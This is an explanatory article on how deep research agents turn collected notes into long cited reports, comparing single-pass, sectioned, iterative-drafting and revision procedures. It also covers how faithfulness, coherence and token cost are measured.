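# Writing a long report from notes with a language model: one pass or several drafts

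## What happens when a language model writes a report from notes?

A deep research agent is a system of one or more language models that searches for sources, takes notes and writes a cited report. A user asks it a question that no single web page answers, such as how the world's largest insurers compare. Google's agent takes several minutes to do this, according to its documentation page, *Gemini Deep Research agent*. According to *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent often goes through hundreds of web pages and writes a report of more than 10,000 tokens. A token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, is about three-quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so such a report runs to 7,500 words or more.

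The system usually writes from the extracts, summaries and source addresses it collected during its search, not from the pages themselves. Even after a good search, the report may omit a finding, state a cautious one too strongly, or explain the same thing in two places.

### From question to text

*Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides these systems into four components. Query planning breaks the question into simpler ones. Information acquisition searches and reads. Memory management controls which findings stay available, and answer generation turns them into a text with sources.

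Zhu and colleagues use the insurers to illustrate their own system. A first agent, the Context Builder, splits the topic into parts and lists them in an index file. The parts are rankings of the top ten companies and, for each company, its finances over five years, its dividends, its credit ratings and its business in China. The agent changes the index as it learns more about the subject. Some products also let the user change the plan. Google, for example, offers a mode in which the agent first returns its plan for the user to correct or approve.

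The Context Builder then sends search queries, opens pages, stores a raw copy of each useful page in one folder and writes notes in another. Every statement in the notes cites a stored page. Other systems divide this work among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which a lead agent saves its plan and sends out subagents, which search different aspects of the question at the same time and return condensed findings.

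Condensing is a large part of the whole process, and Anthropic calls compression the essence of search. The system in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a short written answer to each search question and discards the documents behind it. Systems condense mainly to save space. In *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models had to write survey articles from the papers that published surveys cite. For many of the tasks, those papers came to more than a million words, or over 1.3 million tokens. Most current models can't take in that much at once, so a model first summarized each paper separately.

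If a summary leaves out a detail, such as a figure, a model that sees only summaries cannot recover it from them. The model may still produce the figure from its training, but then it has no source for it.

*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents in which an orchestrator ends the research and hands over to a writer once it judges the material sufficient or reaches a computing limit. In *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026), a model estimates the progress of the research, and the search ends when the estimate reaches 90%.

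The writing then starts, often with an outline. In the insurer example, a second agent, the Report Writer, takes over. It has no web tools and uses the collected files as its only source of facts. Systems differ in when they add citations. The writer in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* turns its note identifiers into a bibliography, whereas Anthropic gives the finished report and the documents to a separate agent that finds where citations belong.

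### One token after another

Most language models are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time, each token depending on all the tokens before it. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, give the standard formula. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

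To write a report, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the instructions, the notes and its own text so far. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A report of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 such steps.

All of this has to fit into the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Output has a separate, lower limit. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, Google's research agent accepts 1,048,576 tokens and returns at most 65,536, or about 49,000 words. Compressed notes and a long report will therefore often fit into one window. It is less certain that the model will use all of the notes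 equally well, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser* that once the model has emitted a token, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". Suppose an insurer has 50 million customers in the notes, but the model writes 5 million in its second paragraph. The context then contains both numbers, and every later paragraph depends on both. The model can add a correction further down, but it cannot delete the error, move a paragraph, or rewrite an introduction that describes something the rest of the text doesn't include.

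A model can plan a report even when writing in one pass. Many models first produce reasoning tokens, which OpenAI describes as tokens that a model uses internally before its visible answer. A model can use these to outline the report or check a number against the notes, but it still writes the visible text from start to finish.

Diffusion language models start from a corrupted or masked sequence and refine it in several rounds, many tokens at a time. Diab kept the token-by-token method but trained small models to move a cursor, insert and delete. When such a model had just typed a word twice by mistake, it deleted the repetition with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87. But the ability to delete helps only if the mistake is detected, and the models rarely caught a wrong word that was plausible in its place. A wrong customer number in a report is that sort of error.

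To change a sentence, an ordinary model has to generate a new text, with the old text as part of its input.

### Four ways to write the report

Writing procedures differ in how many generations they use and in what the context window contains each time.

| Procedure | What the model reads | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass writing | The plan, all the notes, and its own text so far | Only the text still to come |
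| Section-by-section writing | The outline, the notes for one section, and in some systems the earlier sections | Sections still to come; finished ones only if a review reopens them |
| Drafting during research | The plan, the current draft, and the search results so far | The whole draft, and the next search |
| Revision | The finished report, usually with feedback, and sometimes new evidence | Any passage within the scope of the revision |

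In single-pass writing, the model gets the plan and all the notes and writes the whole report in one generation. Prateek's report writer gets the final research plan and the full record of queries, answers and collected facts, and writes the report in one go, as does the writer in LangChain's *Open Deep Research*. In their single-pass condition, Zhang and colleagues join the numbered summaries of all the papers, append the request, and let the model write.

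In section-by-section writing, the model writes each section in a separate generation or working session, usually with only the notes chosen for that section. Zhu and colleagues' Report Writer drafts an outline in its first session and writes one section in each later session. It checks every section against a list of criteria before moving on.

When a model writes a report section by section, the result depends a lot on whether it can see the earlier sections. In the staged procedure of Zhang and colleagues, the model writes each section using the plan, detailed notes for that section and all previous sections. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a system in which several agents research and write their sections at the same time, sharing a detailed plan but none of each other's text. This saves time, but an agent can't check whether another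 section already explains the same term.

Drafting during research reverses the usual order. The system of Han and colleagues writes a first draft before it has searched for anything, mostly from what the model knows from training. Each round then has three steps:

1. The model reads the question, the plan, the draft and all earlier search results, and formulates a new search question aimed at a gap in the draft.
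2. The system searches and condenses what it finds into an answer.
3. The model rewrites the draft, adding the new information or correcting what was there.

The rounds continue until the system ends the search or reaches a maximum number. *AgentCPM-Report* (AgentCPM Team, 2026) describes a related design that alternates between drafting from evidence and deepening the analysis, and changes the outline as the text grows. In both systems, the unfinished text influences what the agent looks for next.

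Revision starts from a finished report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) defines it as a series of turns. In each turn, the agent writes a new report from the original question, all earlier drafts and all the feedback on them, so it has to regenerate even the sentences that nobody wanted to change. But in the final polishing step of Zhang and colleagues' staged procedure, GPT-5.2 often referred back to the previous draft instead of writing out the full text. One of their analyses leaves out 37 of 96 tasks for this reason.

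A system can also limit what a revision can change. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, a Global Editor reads the assembled draft and lists repetitions and conflicts, and Local Editors then each rewrite one assigned section. They see the whole draft but use only the facts and citations already in it. If two sections give different figures for the same quantity, a Local Editor can make them match, but it has no new evidence about which is right.

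### Faithfulness and coherence

Faithfulness is the degree to which the statements in a report match what its notes and sources support, at the strength they support it. Coherence is the degree to which a report reads as one connected text, without contradiction, repetition or broken order. A report can have either quality without the other. Take three invented notes about a town that made its buses free:

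- **Note 1, town council:** The town abolished bus fares in March 2022. Ridership rose 18% over the following year.
- **Note 2, passenger survey:** Of 400 new riders, 60% had walked or cycled before and 12% had driven.
- **Note 3, road agency:** Car traffic in the centre fell 4% over the same year. Roadworks closed a main road for five months of it.

The first report is faithful but disjointed:

> Car traffic in the centre fell 4%, in a year when roadworks closed a main road for five months (note 3). Of 400 new riders, 12% had driven before and 60% had walked or cycled (note 2). The town abolished bus fares in March 2022. Ridership rose 18% over the following year (note 1).

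The second is smooth but wrong:

> When the town abolished bus fares in March 2022, residents began to leave their cars at home. Ridership rose 18% within a year (note 1). Most of the new passengers were former drivers (note 2), and traffic in the centre fell 4% as a result (note 3).

The notes support every statement in the first report, but the reader learns about a fall in traffic and a group of "new riders" before learning that the buses became free. The second report is in a sensible order but contains errors. In it, most new riders are former drivers, when the survey figure was only 12%. The road agency gave no cause for the fall in traffic, and the report omits the roadworks, which are an obvious alternative explanation. All three citations lead to real notes on the right subject, so a reader who doesn't open them has no reason to suspect errors.

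The phrase "as a result" ties the last sentence together, but it also makes a causal claim. Notes from different sources are mostly separate facts, so a writer who wants a connected text has to supply the links between them. Some links, such as "over the same year", only arrange the material, while others make claims that need their own evidence. A procedure that improves a report's flow can therefore add unsupported claims.

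Faithfulness is also narrower than truth. If the road agency miscounted the cars, a perfectly faithful report repeats the wrong figure.

### Why comparisons are difficult

Few systems use one procedure alone. Han and colleagues' system keeps a draft throughout the research, but a final agent writes the report from the accumulated answers and revisions once the search is over. Zhu and colleagues' system writes section by section, then reviews the whole report and can send individual sections back for more work. The LongCat system combines parallel section writing with revision. When one such system outperforms another, the result is weak evidence about the writing procedure, because the two may also differ in their models, searches and notes. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* states that its overall scores do not isolate the contribution of the pipeline, any one data source or any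 one stage of training.

A controlled experiment also has to state which steps differ between the procedures it compares. Zhang and colleagues gave both of their procedures the same paper summaries and ran the same models through each, so luck in searching can't explain a difference between the reports. But besides dividing the report into sections, their staged procedure makes an explicit plan, goes back to the full text of selected papers and polishes the result at the end. The full text gives it details that the single-pass procedure lacks. If the staged report contains more correct facts, the cause may be the division into sections or simply better notes.

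Each additional generation also takes more computation, because the model has to process its input again. Writing ten sections separately, each with the same 100,000 tokens of notes, requires a million tokens of input, while a single pass requires 100,000. Selecting notes for each section reduces the total but risks leaving out one that the section needs. Given the same notes and the same model, which way of writing produces a report that is faithful to the notes and still reads as one text, and when is the improvement worth the additional generations?

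## How are faithfulness and coherence measured in a long report?

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues point out in *DeepFact* (2026) that a report can contain hundreds of claims, and that checking just one can take an expert hours. Most evaluations therefore use a model judge, a language model that checks claims against sources or scores the report. To measure faithfulness, the judge can split the report into claims and check each one. Coherence depends on how the parts of the report fit together, and most evaluations measure it only by asking the judge to rate the whole text.

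### Checking a report claim by claim

A claim is a single checkable statement, so one sentence can contain several. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* describes a typical check:

1. A program splits the report at blank lines, and a model lists the claims in each piece, together with the web addresses cited for them.
2. The program fetches the cited pages, and a small model summarizes them to save cost.
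3. The judge compares each claim with the summaries of its cited pages and labels it as supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced.

The labels yield two percentages:

citation accuracy = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation

groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a report makes 200 claims and cites sources for 120 of them, and the judge finds that the sources support 90 of those 120. Citation accuracy is 90/120, or 75%, and groundedness is 90/200, or 45%. The 80 uncited claims may well be true, but the reader has no source for them.

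Citation accuracy can change without groundedness changing, and vice versa. If an editor deletes the citations for the 30 unsupported claims but keeps the claims, citation accuracy rises to 100% and groundedness stays at 45%. In practice, first drafts by OpenAI's agent averaged 63.6% for citation accuracy and 28.8% for groundedness on one set of questions. If a writing procedure adds linking sentences that make new claims without citations, groundedness falls but citation accuracy doesn't change, so a comparison that reports only citation accuracy won't show the drop.

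The judge's labels depend heavily on how the model splits sentences into claims in the first step. The smooth but wrong report about free buses said that traffic in the centre "fell 4% as a result". If the model lists only the claim that traffic fell 4%, the judge will find it in the road agency's figures and label it supported. The judge can catch the false causal claim only if the model keeps the words "as a result" when it extracts the claim.

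The judge also compares the report with web pages rather than with the notes. If a note contains a wrong figure and the writer copies it correctly, the judge counts the claim as unsupported, although the writing was faithful. If a summary in step 2 leaves out a figure, the judge can rate a correct claim as insufficiently evidenced. When two procedures write from the same notes, both kinds of error affect both reports, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone.

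Neither percentage shows what a report leaves out. A report consisting of one well-sourced claim would get 100% on both. Coverage fills this gap. Experts write a list of criteria for each question, such as facts that a good report should contain, and give each criterion a weight w. The judge then gives each a score s of 1 if the report covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all:

coverage = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

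For the bus question, the criteria might be the 18% rise in ridership (weight 3), most new riders having walked or cycled before (weight 3), and the roadworks (weight 2). The faithful but disjointed report meets all three and scores 100%, while the smooth one meets only the first and scores 3/8, or 37.5%. Some question sets also include negatively weighted criteria for content a report should avoid, such as misinformation. Meeting one of these lowers the numerator, but the denominator includes only the positive weights.

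Coverage scores don't penalize length, so a writing procedure that produces longer reports has an advantage. In the experiment in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, reports from Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research averaged 9,452 tokens, compared with 4,516 for the other agents, which partly explains why they covered more. The criteria also come from experts who saw the question but not the notes, so an item missing from the report may already have been missing from the notes.

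### The two scores of DeepResearch Bench

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 research tasks from specialists in 22 fields and proposed two scores, FACT for citations and RACE for report quality.

FACT is a version of the claim check. A model pairs each cited statement with the address it cites, and merges pairs that give the same fact from the same page. The judge then answers yes or no to whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over all tasks, with a report without citations counted as zero. "Effective citations" is the average number of supported pairs per report. If each cited claim in the 200-claim example had one source and none repeated another, FACT would give 75% citation accuracy and 90 effective citations, and would not count the 80 uncited claims. The number of effective citations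 matters because a report can have high citation accuracy while citing very little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search reached 94% accuracy with fewer than ten effective citations per task.

Du and colleagues tested the FACT judge against human verdicts on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Errors of this size have little effect on a comparison between two procedures, as long as the judge makes them at the same rates on both. If one procedure's true citation accuracy is 75%, the judge will measure about 74% (0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.08). If the other's is 90%, the judge will measure about 87%, so the difference shrinks from 15 points to 13.

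RACE works quite differently. For each task, the judge first sets weights for four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It then writes detailed criteria for each quality and scores two reports on them side by side, the new report and a reference report. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time tended to give everything high marks. If the weighted totals are T for the new report and R for the reference, the result is:

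RACE = 100 × T ÷ (T + R)

A score of 50 therefore means that the judge rated the report equal to the reference. If the new report's total is 6 and the reference's is 8, the score is 43. A score of 45 means the report's total was 82% of the reference's (45/55). Google's Deep Research agent produced the reference reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. When Du and colleagues scored other reports by the same product, the average was 48.9, close to the expected 50.

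RACE measures almost nothing about faithfulness. The judge doesn't open the sources, and a model removes the citations before scoring because long citation formats interfere with the judging. RACE is also a weak measure of coherence, since a procedure could make reports noticeably easier to read and hardly change the score. In a sample weighting that Du and colleagues give for a task on charging stations, readability counts for 15% of the total. Suppose two reports score 8 out of 10 on everything, and better writing raises the readability of one to 9. Its total rises to 8.15, and its RACE score against the other rises from 50 to 50.5.

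Du and colleagues also compared RACE with expert opinion, using reports by four agents on 50 Chinese tasks. The judge preferred the same report as the experts in 71.3% of pairs, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68.4%). Averaged over all the tasks, its scores had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts', but that rests on only four data points, one per agent. An average over many tasks is therefore much more reliable than a judgment on a single pair. Two reports that the same model wrote from the same notes will probably also be closer in quality than reports by two rival products, and so harder to rank.

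Scores from different years may not be comparable. In May 2026, *DeepResearch Bench* announced on its project page that GPT-5.5 would replace Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because Google was retiring Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project keeps the two judges' results on separate leaderboards. If one paper reports a RACE score of 50 for single-pass writing under the old judge and another reports 53 for section-by-section writing under the new one, the three-point difference may come from the change of judge.

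Another weakness is that criteria written by a model can differ from what experts consider important. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) addresses this by using 9,430 yes-or-no criteria taken from reports by human experts.

### Why coherence is harder to measure

No coherence measure counts coherent and incoherent sentences the way faithfulness measures count supported claims. RACE includes coherence under readability, which Du and colleagues define as clear structure, fluent language and ease of understanding. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* has a presentation score made up of ten yes-or-no questions. The ones about coherence cover whether sections follow a logical order and build on one another without needless repetition, whether transitions explain what comes next, and whether the same concept keeps the same name. The others cover things like headings, tables, cross-references and valid formatting.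 None of the ten covers contradictions between sections.

Almost every report does well on these questions. When five agents wrote first drafts for three sets of questions, their average presentation scores ranged from 89.6% to 99.9%, with 14 of the 15 above 90%. For the same drafts, average coverage ranged from 39% to 80% and citation accuracy from 63% to 83%. Even the small differences in presentation scores have little to do with coherence. Sonar Deep Research came last, at around 90%, because its reports consistently failed the question about using lists and tables, and failing one question out of ten lowers the score by ten points. If single-pass reports already get 98%, a better procedure can gain at most two points, so a finding of "no difference in presentation" is close to meaningless.

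Repetition is a particular risk when agents write sections in parallel, and it should be easier to measure than most aspects of coherence. The presentation score includes a question about repetition that builds on the redundancy criterion of an earlier evaluation, DeepResearch-ReportEval, but allows short recaps that serve a purpose. A single point covers both this question and whether sections build on one another, so a separate redundancy score would show the problem more clearly. FACT detects repeated statements that cite the same page but removes them before scoring, so the repetition doesn't lower a report's FACT score.

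Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, break the problem into smaller parts. They compare two reports on the same question along eight dimensions:

- At the level of the whole report, they ask whether it takes a clear position on the question, whether each section has a role in the argument, and whether definitions and numbers stay compatible throughout.
- From passage to passage, they ask whether the report introduces concepts before using them and whether each paragraph follows from the one before.
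- For the argument itself, they ask whether there is enough relevant evidence, whether the report explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion, and whether it states limits and counterarguments.

For every pair of reports, a model turns each dimension into a specific question and points to the passages where the answer should be. Judging which report is better can separate two reports that would both score 98% on a checklist. The comparison covers only the reasoning inside the reports, not whether the facts are correct.

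Their examples include errors that a claim-by-claim check could miss. One report on household incomes in China assigned 1%, 10%, 45% and 25% of all households to various social strata, and described one more as "the lower half of 75% of all households". These add up to more than 100%, though each figure looks plausible alone and could have a source that supports it. Another report advised someone on whether to leave a job for a funded doctorate at Princeton. It set out the financial risks, then opened the next paragraph with "From a career development perspective" and listed the benefits. The transition reads smoothly, and a judge that looks for transition phrases would find one, but the report never weighs the risks against the benefits.

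Even trained people find some of this hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues had three experts compare the reports and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for the overall verdict was 0.37 without criteria and 0.71 with the specific questions. It was between 0.68 and 0.78 on seven of the eight dimensions, but only 0.42 on internal consistency. The experts may have agreed less there because finding a contradiction requires remembering a number or definition from many pages earlier. Contradictions between sections are also one of the main things a comparison of writing procedures needs to detect.

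### How far can the judges be trusted?

Researchers can test a model judge by comparing it with human experts, but experts make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports. Each specialist proposed questions from a field they had published in, then picked the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers, and about four in five of these were false. The researchers created the false claims by altering sentences from the reports, for instance reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attaching the wrong reference.

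The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have got about 80%, so the specialists must have accepted many false ones. This shows that an expert's first verdict is not a safe standard for testing a judge. The error rate of about 40% can't be assumed to hold for ordinary claims, because the researchers designed the errors to be plausible and used far more of them than a normal report contains. The specialists did much better when they had someone else's evidence to examine. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds, in which AI agents challenged the existing verdicts and the specialists accepted a change only if the agent had the stronger evidence.

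These specialists had to decide whether a claim holds up against the scientific literature. That is harder than deciding whether one particular page supports it, which was the task of the people who tested the FACT judge. The specialists' standard is closer to a measure of truth than of faithfulness. Huang and colleagues chose it because a cited source can itself be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen.

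Older automatic checkers, which mostly compare claims with short search excerpts, were right on 52.5% to 58.5% of the claims in this test set. The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches for whole documents and asks follow-up questions about each. It was right on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores may be somewhat too high, because versions of the checker had proposed some of the corrections to the test set's labels. With GPT-4.1, checking costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a 200-claim report. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces this to about $42, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

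Checker errors make the difference in faithfulness between two writing procedures look smaller than it is. Assume for simplicity that a checker is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims. If it is right 83% of the time, a true difference of 15 points will appear as about 10. If it is right 55% of the time, the same difference will appear as 1.5 points, and the two procedures will probably look equally faithful in a small experiment.

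Models that judge coherence and argument often disagree with experts. Zhao and colleagues tested 16 models against the majority verdict of three experts. A model got credit only if it chose the same report as the experts in both orders of presentation, since judges can favor whichever report comes first. On 102 pairs from existing research benchmarks, agreement ranged from 43% to 74%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, and the ranking of the models means little. A judge the researchers trained for this task reached 74.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better. But when the *DeepResearch Bench* team changed its judge to GPT-5.5, agreement with experts on which of two reports was better rose by less than two points, to 73.0%.

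Zhao and colleagues also tried to mislead the judges. They made altered versions of 300 reports, and two people checked that the content and reasoning had not changed in substance. Of the five kinds of alteration, padding worked most consistently. The judges tended to prefer a version that repeated the same points in other words. Extra headings and numbering also swayed some judges, as did labeling existing statements as "evidence". The specially trained judge resisted most of these tricks but was still swayed by length.

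A judge biased toward longer reports can reward repetition, which adds length but makes a report less coherent. Writing each section separately can also add length, as can revising in response to requests for more detail. If the judge rates such a report above one written in a single pass, the extra length may be the reason, and researchers would need to compare reports of similar length to find out.

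In another test, Zhao and colleagues damaged the reasoning itself, for example by removing the step that connects a piece of evidence to its conclusion. OpenAI's o3 overlooked missing steps and breaks between neighboring passages more often than several other judges. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reason may fill in the missing step and then treat the argument as complete. Such a judge would score too generously any procedure that tends to lose the connections between passages.

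## Why do some systems write the whole report in one pass?

Developers who chose single-pass writing give two main reasons. A model that has all the notes and its own earlier text in context should write a more connected report, and one generation takes less computation than many. LangChain adopted single-pass writing for Open Deep Research, its open-source agent, after trying parallel writing twice.

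### How LangChain stopped writing sections in parallel

Martin (2025), one of the developers, describes three versions. In the first, from late 2024, a model turned the user's request into a list of sections. Several workers then researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the program joined the results. This was fast and didn't require the model to call tools such as search engines by itself, which models did unreliably at the time. But the reports were sometimes disjointed.

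The second version used agents that could call tools and plan their research more freely. But each agent still wrote its own section in parallel, and the reports were still disjointed.

In the third version, the agents only do research. According to LangChain, a supervisor gives each agent a subtopic, and the agent returns a detailed answer with its sources, leaving out irrelevant search results. The supervisor orders more research if something is missing. The model then writes the report in one pass from all the findings and a research brief that sums up what the user wants.

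The second version is the most informative of the three because Martin had changed how the agents did their research but kept the parallel writing, and the problem remained. This suggests that the parallel writing caused it. The evidence is thin because it rests on the developers' impressions. Martin reports a RACE score of 43.5 for the third version and none for the earlier ones.

LangChain's complaint also applies only to agents that write at the same time. The older code that LangChain still publishes includes a version that writes sections one after another and a version that writes them in parallel. LangChain describes the first as focused on quality and the second as optimized for speed. Its experience is therefore evidence against using writers that can't see each other's text, but it doesn't show that a single pass is better than writing the sections in order.

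LangChain still divides the research among several agents. Its example is a request to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. When one agent researched all three, it had to carry search results about each company into its searches about the others, and it tended to research each one less deeply. Details about OpenAI's training methods don't help an agent research DeepMind's philosophy, but they do help a writer compare the two companies, which helps explain why LangChain doesn't divide up the writing.

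### What the model has in view

In a single pass, the model writes each sentence with all the notes and all its earlier text in its context. An agent that writes one of several sections in parallel usually has neither. Suppose two agents write the report about free buses in parallel, one covering passengers and the other traffic. The traffic agent gets only the road agency's note. Without the finding that just 12% of the surveyed new riders had driven before, it can't estimate how much of the fall in traffic the buses might explain. Neither agent can see the other's section, so the report may explain the end of fares twice or not at all.

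A model that writes the whole report in one pass has both the survey and its own earlier sentence about the fares in its context when it writes about traffic. A model that writes the sections in order also has that sentence, but it has the survey result only if the passenger section includes it or the system selects the survey note for both sections.

Coherence is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid writing sections in parallel than to avoid writing them in order. Even in a single pass, the model may overlook a note or repeat a point it made 5,000 tokens earlier. Having all the notes and the earlier text in view makes a connected report possible, but experiments are needed to show whether the model writes one.

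### Two more systems without a test of the writing step

Prateek's Deep Researcher Reflect Evolve (January 2026) writes the whole report in one pass because Prateek expected a writer with access to the whole research record to connect findings from different searches, keep a consistent tone and include more specific facts. A single pass also takes less time and computation than repeatedly refining a draft, which is what Han and colleagues' system does.

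The system scored 46.21 on RACE, so its total was about 86% of the reference's. It did better on readability (48.21) than on comprehensiveness (43.44). OpenAI's agent had nearly the same overall score, 46.45, but was a point lower on readability and three points higher on comprehensiveness. We would expect this pattern if writing in a single pass made the text connected but left too little room for detail. However, a search that found less would also lower comprehensiveness. The readability score may also be partly due to the system's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the benchmark's usual judge at the time and may have favored its own style.

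Prateek did not test another way of writing reports from the same research, so the score doesn't show that the single pass helped. An earlier system by Prateek scored only 34.72, but it also researched its subtopics separately, so the improvement may come from better research. Prateek also reports no citation scores, so the effect on faithfulness is unknown.

The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, changed in a similar way. The first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), used a coding assistant called Aider to write the paper section by section, and reviewed each section once as it went along. It left out citations at first, then searched for references in up to 20 rounds. The finished draft was often wordy and repetitive, so a further step refined it.

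Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, replaced this with what they call a simpler procedure, in which the system generates the paper in a single pass and a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 then reviews and improves it. The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance. This is weak evidence for the new writing step, because Yamada and colleagues did not test it by itself, and the new version also came up with ideas differently, searched through many more possible experiments and checked its figures with a model that reads images. They also found inaccurate figure captions and an unclear description of the method in the accepted paper.

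Later systems of this kind do more work on a paper after drafting it. The one in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) keeps the second version's checks of formatting and figures, adds checks of logical consistency and reviews by other models, and repeats this cycle three times. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that drafts a full paper and then revises it until a model reviewer gives it at least 8 out of 10 or it reaches the review limit. Their developers evidently didn't think a first complete draft was good enough to submit.

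### What limits a single pass?

A model can't write more in one generation than its output limit allows. Anthropic gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, for Claude Fable 5.2 and its other current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same figure. AI Toolbox's *Gemini context window token limits 2026* (2026) lists a default limit of 65,536 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the same as the maximum in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

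These limits leave enough room for most research reports. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose reports average about 26,000 tokens, which is long for a research agent. Its main model, Claude Sonnet 4, accepted 200,000 tokens and could return 64,000, according to Google Cloud's *Claude Sonnet 4*, so it had room to read the roughly 67,000 tokens of evidence the system collects and write the report in one pass. Li and colleagues argue, however, that this much evidence makes writing in a single context computationally hard. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped at 8,192 tokens, according to *model context windows*, so it would have needed at least four generations for a 26,000-token report.

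A model may also stop long before it reaches its limit. *LongWeave* (2025) compared the lengths requested with the lengths models produced. Most models missed the target, and by more when the target was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 874 tokens on average when asked for 1,000, and 1,585 when asked for 8,000. Newer models may do better, as Qwen3 models already did compared with Qwen2.5. Longer texts were not better in general, and many of the models that wrote more got lower scores.

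This matters most for reports with many topics. If a model writes 10,000 tokens on 25 topics in one pass, each topic gets an average of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. If it writes each topic separately, sections of about 1,000 tokens, which a model like the one above can nearly reach, add up to a report of 25,000. The extra length may add useful detail or padding.

A model writing in one pass also has to divide up its space early. In the report on the ten largest insurers, a model that uses 2,500 tokens on the first company needs 25,000 to treat all ten in the same depth. If it adjusts only at the fourth company, it can shorten the remaining profiles but can't go back and shorten the first three. Planning the length of each part before writing reduces the risk. The AI Scientist's separate review stage deals with the problem afterwards, but requires a second round of generation.

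### What does each procedure cost?

The averages that Li and colleagues published for Claude Sonnet 4 allow an estimate of token use. Per report, their system collected 67,237 tokens of evidence and wrote 26,127 tokens in 24.78 steps. Rounding these figures, let E = 67,000 be the number of tokens in the notes, R = 26,000 the number in the report, and n = 25 the number of sections, so that each section is R/n = 1,040 tokens long. The calculation leaves out instructions, outlines and reasoning tokens.

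In a single pass, the model reads the notes once and writes the report once:

E + R = 67,000 + 26,000 = 93,000 tokens

Now suppose the model writes the sections in order and rereads all the notes and the whole draft each time. It reads the notes 25 times. Before the first section there is no draft to read, before the second there is one section, and before the last there are 24. On average the model rereads 12 sections per step, which adds up to (n − 1)R/2 tokens. The total is:

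nE + (n − 1)R/2 + R = 1,675,000 + 312,000 + 26,000 = 2,013,000 tokens

That is almost 22 times as much as a single pass, and most of it comes from rereading the notes. If the system instead selects notes for each section, and each note goes to exactly one section, the model reads the notes only once in total:

E + (n − 1)R/2 + R = 67,000 + 312,000 + 26,000 = 405,000 tokens

Selecting notes removes about 84% of the difference. The rest comes from rereading earlier sections. Using some notes in more than one section adds a little to the total, which would rise to 472,000 if every note were used in two sections.

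Parallel writing uses the fewest tokens when the agents work from selected notes. A single pass saves no tokens over that method. Both handle 93,000 tokens, because parallel agents don't read each other's sections.

If the model revises by reading all the notes and the finished report and then writing the report again, it uses another 119,000 tokens, more than the first version took. A system that drafts during research might start with a full-length draft and run ten search rounds, each of which adds a tenth of the notes and ends with a complete rewrite. The model would then read 628,500 tokens and write 286,000. Real systems may start with a shorter draft or run a different number of rounds.

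Reading and writing don't cost the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. At these prices, the procedures cost:

| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single pass | 67,000 | 26,000 | $1.58 |
| Parallel sections, selected notes | 67,000 | 26,000 | $1.58 |
| Single pass and one revision | 160,000 | 52,000 | $3.36 |
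| Sections in order, selected notes | 379,000 | 26,000 | $4.07 |
| Parallel sections, all notes | 1,675,000 | 26,000 | $14.44 |
| Ten rounds of drafting during research | 628,500 | 286,000 | $16.47 |
| Sections in order, all notes | 1,987,000 | 26,000 | $16.94 |

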